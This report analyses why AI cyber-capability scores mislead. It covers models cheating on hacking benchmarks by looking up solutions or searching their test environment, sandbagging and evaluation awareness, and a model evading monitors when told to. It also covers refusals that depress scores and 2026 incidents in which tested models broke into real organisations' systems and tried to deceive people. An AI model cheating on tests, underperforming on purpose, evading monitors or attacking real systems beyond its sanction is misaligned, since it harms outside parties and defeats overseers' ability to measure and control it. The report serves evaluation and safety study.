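Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the entire difference of 15 percentage points to cheating. This probably overstates the effect of cheating, because a model that looks up a solution might have solved the challenge anyway. The pass rate without cheating rose to 36.0% with the simple rule and 34.4% with the strict rule. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, eight of them without cheating. With the simple rule, it passed 20 without cheating. A better estimate of the inflation is about seven points, the difference between 41.5% and 34.4%.

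"Cheating" is also a harsh word for what the models did when no rule forbade it, since the researchers had given them web search tools and hadn't told them not to look for solutions. The score is misleading either way. Even with the strict rule, eight models produced 11 passes that involved cheating. The number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which a model searched its test environment rose from 15 to 20.

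### Why other audits found less cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its own test records for cheating in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating led to a solution in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. The UK's AISI found attempted cheating by every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

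| Audit | Rule against cheating | Runs with attempted cheating | Runs passed with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis and colleagues | None | 33.0% | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Simple | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Strict | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| CAISI, Cybench | None on looking up solutions | Not given | At least 0.3% |
| AISI, five models | Yes | 7.8% to 14.1% | None found in published results |

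Dreadnode's 37.1% and CAISI's 0.3% differ partly because the first is a share of passes and the second is a share of all runs. Out of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), still about 50 times CAISI's.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't explain CAISI's low rate, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had not instructed models to avoid looking up solutions on Cybench.

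Differences in the models and tools probably explain more. CAISI's records covered older models. CAISI found only four Cybench runs solved with online answers, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Those models had to fetch web pages with general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode supplied web search tools.

The two teams also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted a run only if the cheating directly produced the solution, whereas Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had, for instance, searched for the competition's name together with the challenge, even if it found nothing useful. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers rated their confidence in each detection, and CAISI reported only detections with an average rating of at least 5 out of 10. CAISI therefore treats its figure as a lower bound.

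AISI's tasks have explicit rules, and its rates of 7.8% to 14.1% are fairly close to Dreadnode's rates of attempted cheating when the instructions also had a rule. Attempted cheating doesn't necessarily raise published scores, however. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reads transcripts by hand before publishing results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

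Developers rarely offer similar assurance. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards or technical reports of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found no mention of checking hacking scores for cheating. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs from its software engineering scores but didn't report doing the same for its hacking scores. The developers may have checked without mentioning it, or cut off internet access during the tests, so Dreadnode's rates may not apply to the scores in a card.

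### Cheating that takes skill

Some shortcuts show very little ability. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. It instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader accepted this as a solution.

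Other shortcuts may take more skill than the task itself. AISI once gave a model a challenge that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests was, according to The Decoder, an attempt to get a benchmark's solution. A flag obtained that way should not count towards the benchmark score, but the break-in is better evidence of hacking ability than solving most benchmark tasks. An evaluator who only deletes such a run from the results loses that evidence.

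### Solutions remembered from training

Solutions that a model saw in training can raise its score even when it has no internet access. Transcripts are less useful for detecting this, because a remembered answer can look like a quick insight. Evaluators can instead withhold the tools and materials needed to solve the task and count how many answers the model still gets right.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave models BOTS v1, a defensive test in which they investigate two attacks using a company's security records. The records and questions have been public since 2017. The table compares the models' normal scores with their scores when they saw only the questions.

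| Model | With records and tools | Questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Some answers may be easy to guess, so these results are consistent with memorisation but don't prove it. They also don't mean that half of Opus 4.8's score was false. If each model with tools also earned the points it could get from the questions alone, then Opus 4.8 earned 43.9 of the other 50 points (88%), Terra earned 90% of its remaining points, and GPT-5.5 earned only 58%. Opus 4.8 and Terra therefore seem to investigate well, while GPT-5.5's normal score may overstate its ability much more.

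There is less evidence that models memorised hacking challenges. Palisade's agent got some InterCode flags right without solving the challenges, but most of those flags looked guessable. CAISI found that models often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded, which suggests that those older models had not memorised many of them. They could still have remembered how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag.

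### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Most cyber ranges are built so that an attack is always possible. AISI describes its ranges as networks in which experts have planted a chain of flaws that begins after the attacker has gained access. A real network may have no such chain, or it may have easier openings that nobody intended. The planted flaws therefore probably make a range easier to attack than a well-maintained network, but not necessarily easier than a neglected one.

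The absence of defenders is easier to study, because researchers can add them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military exercise, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company exercise, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

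These results show that a perfect score on an undefended range can be a poor predictor of whether the same attack would work against an active defence. But the defenders secured the machines during the attack as well as watching for intruders, so some attacks may have failed because the defenders had already removed the planted flaws. In one set-up, a single defender had full control of every machine on the network, and few companies would give an AI agent that much control. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for a company that sells cyber ranges, and both companies would benefit from demand for ranges with AI defenders.

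Detection alone may not be enough either. In the company exercise, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times as quickly as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but the smaller model then failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Leaving defenders out of a test therefore inflates the result more for some target companies than for others. An undefended range may fairly represent the companies that seemed not to notice Hacktron's repeated crashes. AISI has also tried models on a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing, although finding a weakness is only part of a successful attack.

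### Refusals counted as failures

Refusals can lower a score far more than cheating raises it. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, for a total of 117 runs per model, and counted refusals as failures. They tested the GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI verified their account.

| Model | Runs refused before verification | Score before verification | Score after verification |
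|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0% | Not applicable |

Sol's 9.4% corresponds to 11 successful runs, so all its failures were refusals. All but one of Terra's failures were also refusals. If refusals are ignored, the first scores would make Sol look much weaker than DeepSeek v4 Flash, a freely downloadable model that refused nothing and scored 86.4%.

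Verification may not explain all of Sol's improvement. Kassianik and colleagues note that OpenAI could have changed other things between the two tests. Luna's score fell, and so did Sol's score on the defensive test, from 91.4% to 78.8%. Still, the recorded refusals almost certainly explain why Sol's first Cybench score was so low.

The wording of a task can affect how often models refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Two testers could therefore get different scores for the same task if they worded it differently.

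Testers can rerun a refused task, as *PentestEval* (2025) did. That benchmark tests the separate stages of a break-in, and the models it tested, most of them older, refused in only six of the 648 runs that asked for an exploit. Rerunning wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, which refused every time. Developers can do better by testing a version that rarely refuses. Refusals are therefore a larger problem for outsiders with ordinary accounts and for developers who test with safeguards on, as Amazon did with Nova Premier.

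### Broken tasks and badly chosen rules

A broken task can also lower a capable model's score. Every model would have scored zero on AISI's impossible challenge. Faults outside the task can have the same effect. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, six of the 117 Cybench runs by another model, MiniMax M3, failed because of connection problems and similar errors. Kassianik and colleagues counted these runs as failures because they wanted to measure the service as customers get it. As a measure of the model's ability, the resulting score could be up to five percentage points too low.

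In Dreadnode's study, Grok 4.20 made 23 runs with the simple rule. It ended 18 of them within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. The researchers excluded all 23. Counting them would have made the rule appear to destroy the model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions in the CyberGym benchmark are too vague, but the share of faulty tasks varies greatly between benchmarks.

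Attempts to prevent cheating can also lower scores. On CVE-Bench, CAISI once forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. It later allowed this but still banned published exploits. Cutting off internet access can lower scores too. CAISI saw models use the internet to install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges, all of which a real attacker could do. It now lets models install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests. This seems a sensible compromise, but a model with full access might still score higher without cheating.

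### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest to measure of the errors that lower scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that sometimes recognised they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These experiments show that models can sandbag under conditions designed to provoke it, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests or how much it has lowered any published hacking score.

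A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it. A model can easily tell that a request to find a hidden flag is an exercise, and might therefore be more willing to attack. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider this absence alongside evidence that the model recognised tests. The warning concerns how the model behaves, not how well it can hack.

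*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that current models may be unlikely to hide deliberate underperformance from basic monitoring, but notes growing concern that such monitoring is fragile. AISI's findings on cheating support that concern. When asked about their attempted cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is therefore a reason for caution about hacking scores, but there is much better evidence that refusals and faulty tasks affect them.

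### Whether the errors cancel

Upward and downward errors affect different models and tasks, so they would cancel out only by chance. In Dreadnode's study, models without a rule against cheating tried to cheat in zero to 65% of runs. Refusal rates in Kassianik and colleagues' study ranged from zero to 100%. Adding a fixed correction to every score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

An average can be correct even when the scores behind it are badly wrong. Suppose a model can solve 24 of 40 easy public challenges and 12 of 40 hard private ones on its own. It looks up solutions to eight more of the public challenges, and it fails eight of the 12 private ones because of refusals and broken tasks. Its reported scores are then 32 on the public set and 4 on the private set. The total of 36 out of 80 is right, but the score on hard challenges is a third of what it should be, and those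 challenges matter most for deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

A single system card can overstate a model's ability on one test and understate it on another. Cybench's solutions are public, so memorized answers may have raised the Sonnet 4.5 card's score of just over 80%. Nobody has shown this, and CAISI found no case of an earlier Claude model solving a Cybench challenge with an online answer. Even if the Cybench score is too high, it would not correct any underestimate on the cyber ranges, where the model worked alone from a plain command line with five attempts at each network.

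## How developers allow for abilities they did not measure

A developer that suspects its tests missed something can act as though the model were more capable than its scores show, because no standard correction can fix a faulty hacking score. It can rate the model higher, set its thresholds low, limit who gets access, monitor what users do, or revise its assessment after release. All of these measures have drawbacks, and they only help if the people making the decisions learn of the findings.

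### Rating a model High as a precaution

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a passing score, called a canary threshold. In OpenAI's view, a model that falls short on any of the three does not have High cyber capability, but passing all three doesn't prove that it does. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

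| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | Whole attacks | 53% of scenarios | 80% of scenarios |

OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and because OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether those runs decided the rating. This is a good reason to treat borderline models as High, because otherwise a few lucky or unlucky runs could determine which safeguards attackers face.

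Other evidence suggested the model might be less capable. It completed none of the long attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. On Irregular's shorter tasks, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had rated below High. It scored 86% against the older model's 100% at attacking simulated networks, and 72% against 80% at finding and exploiting flaws, although Irregular used different scaffolds for the two models.

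If GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't really High in cyber capability, its users faced restrictions that its abilities didn't warrant. OpenAI asked people who often used its riskier hacking functions to verify their identity, and it sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model, which OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed only 47% of the scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, which supports that choice. But Irregular's results suggest that the switch might inconvenience legitimate users without reducing the help an attacker gets.

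A precautionary rating also makes the system card harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", which leaves out the doubt in the card. And once safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out how capable the model is. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Opus 5 that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold then becomes "less consequential", so the company may discuss the question in less detail.

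Developers can make precautions less burdensome by preparing early. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI rated the model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI spent months developing the safeguards it used in February.

### Saying that a threshold cannot be ruled out

OpenAI used similar words about Astra on 7 August 2026, but the model was still in development. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from expert assessments and tests from the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical ability. It ran more tests and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

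OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later and released the model on 3 September. Unlike the February rating, this one started as an open question that the company then tried to settle. The rating contributed to delays in parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had also already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

In Astra's case, the early warning proved right, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. One case can't show how often such warnings are false alarms, and a developer that rarely raises false alarms may also be missing dangerous models.

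### Safety margins and scores at several budgets

Another approach is to set tiered thresholds that trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. Several companies' frameworks do this, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also says companies must consider the benefits to defenders, who lose useful tools if a threshold is too low.

The margin should depend on how much the tests are likely to miss. AISI estimates that the best models can complete tasks of about 2 hours with a small token budget and tasks of 14 hours with a budget 20 times as large. A developer that tests at the small budget but wants to act before models can do 14-hour tasks would therefore need to set its threshold at about 2 hours. The right margin also changes over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

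Developers also need to allow for refusals. In the biology chapter of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, this rule would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's first score from 9.4% to 100%. Sol scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, so 100% would have been a much closer estimate of its ability than 9.4%. But the rule would also give a perfect score to even a weak model that refused every task.

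Developers can avoid choosing a single margin by publishing scores at several budgets. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported ExploitGym results with both two-hour and six-hour limits. On ExploitBench, Anthropic also prompted the model to continue whenever the model stopped early, which raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit. This gain of about 5% suggests that giving up early wasn't a major problem for Opus 5 on that test. Both versions had a limit of 300 turns, so the results don't show what more turns would have added.

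Testing at more budgets takes more computing time and makes the card longer. Results from two budgets can't show where the improvement would stop, but they do show readers that the score depends on the budget.

### Limiting who can use the ability

If a developer has underestimated a model, restricting access limits how many people can exploit the mistake. OpenAI initially offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses such work, and accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter limits.

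Anthropic restricts some cyber tasks more than others. Anyone can use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, because Anthropic thinks this helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, whose source code attackers often don't have. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks removed, but only business customers can get permission to use the model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent.

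These limits probably restrict some users more than the model's ability warrants. Opus 5 is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but its default safeguards are nearly the same as those of Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic loosened the limits on source code to reduce this excess restriction. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately wants.

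OpenAI argues for restrictions now but doesn't expect them to be enough for long. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it predicted that powerful hacking abilities would spread quickly through the industry, and that helping defenders would then become central. On this view, staged access gives defenders time to use a model before attackers get something similar, so slow vetting reduces the benefit.

### Monitoring after release

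Monitoring can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automatic checks on all work that Astra does for outside customers using tools, at "significant compute cost". If a check finds a possibly unauthorised action, the system can stop the task. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

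Monitors can also fail. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this in ordinary tests, but the finding makes a low score from such a model somewhat harder to trust.

Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. Monitors that can block a model while it works caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

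### The Opus 5 card and the incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic's Opus 5 card, published on 24 July 2026, included the UK AISI's findings from three cyber ranges. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It did not finish the industrial range.

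AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack "small enterprise networks with weak security" once it had access to them, and that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable. Anthropic's own tests showed larger differences between the models:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source programs fully exploited, with no hints about the flaw | 0 | 4 | 13 |
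| Success rate on nine CyScenarioBench attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic's first two tests measure whether a model can write exploits for difficult software, and an attacker can get through a weakly protected network without that skill.

Between July and September 2026, AI companies and AISI disclosed that models had acted on real systems during hacking tests:

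| Tests run by or for | Model | Disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an internal research model | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 July | Copied user data and deleted records at one company |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Ran harmful code on 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | 30 July | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped |
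| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 August | 17 unsanctioned actions, some of them meant to deceive real people; no known harm |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 August | Two unsanctioned actions; no known harm |
| OpenAI | Unnamed OpenAI models | 4 August | Broke into a real website |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | September | Broke into outside organisations' systems |

Opus 5 was not involved in any of the July cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar error in Irregular's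 tests of its own models.

AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Ten runs led to unsanctioned actions. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with Sol (3%). These rates are only roughly comparable, because some agents used material that earlier agents had left online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and a person rejected it.

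The incidents don't show that the cards understated the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 saturated its tests. By Anthropic's account, the three break-ins it disclosed in July required only basic methods, well within what the published scores suggested. The two internal research models had no public card for outsiders to compare them with.

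The cards were a worse guide to how the models would behave. Anthropic says that earlier cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but that its pre-release testing "did not warn us" of anything this severe. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test set-ups, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated, but it partly withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

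### Whether correct findings reached decisions

The blog post *It was in the system card* argues that the evaluators measured the dangerous ability correctly and published the result, but that nobody used it to decide how to contain the models. The post contrasts AISI's judgement in the Opus 5 card with AISI's own incident, which began the next day.

The argument is partly right. AISI says in its report that it had considered the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI knew how capable Mythos 5 was because it had tested the model itself. It also had a warning from February, when OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the model had twice made progress by exploiting weaknesses in the test environment that OpenAI hadn't known about.

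But the post overstates how closely the published finding matched the incidents. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, so all its known incidents happened before the Opus 5 card came out. AISI's judgement covered only attacks that start inside a network, whereas Anthropic's models got into real organisations from outside. The most serious part of AISI's incident was the attempt to deceive people, which its ranges were not built to measure.

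Other findings did lead to decisions. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra within about a day of concluding that it might be Critical, and it strengthened safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model passed three tests. In both cases, OpenAI had decided in advance what a result would mean. AISI had no comparable rule linking a model's score to its internet access during tests. AISI now requires testers to justify that access each time, and OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on such conditions with outside testers.

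However, tighter containment may make the scores inaccurately low, since models would lack the internet access that real attackers have. AISI hopes to avoid this by allowing some connections, blocking others, and monitoring the test.

### Revising a card after release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and separate Risk Reports that cover all its models at once. The Risk Reports follow their own schedule, so they can consider evidence that appears after a release. But they don't come out with every model, and someone who reads only the system card will miss any change in the Risk Reports.

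Developers edit published cards, though often in small ways. Anthropic corrected typos and captions in the Claude Opus 4.5 card and added a few clarifications. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it fixed labels and a wrongly described result, among other changes. OpenAI (2026) updated the Astra card in late September with new results on Astra's behaviour and an appendix about a product.

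The most important new evidence from the summer appeared in posts separate from the system cards. Anthropic's September assessment drew on a search of about 481 million records, which shows how much work a thorough revision can take. The company now plans to publish such findings regularly and to set criteria for what it will report and when. A short note in the affected card linking to the new evidence would take very little effort and would help readers who don't follow the company's blog.

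The law gives developers only limited reasons to allow for abilities they did not measure. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU code, which companies choose to sign, has the clearest duty to update. Signatories must revise the report they give to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their case for accepting a model's risks has been seriously weakened. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

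California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also review their general safety framework every year. The law does not generally require developers to revise a model's published report when outsiders later find that the model can do more. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duty to update reports in late 2026. A developer could therefore learn that its card had understated a model's hacking ability, inform the AI Office, and in some cases leave the public card unchanged.
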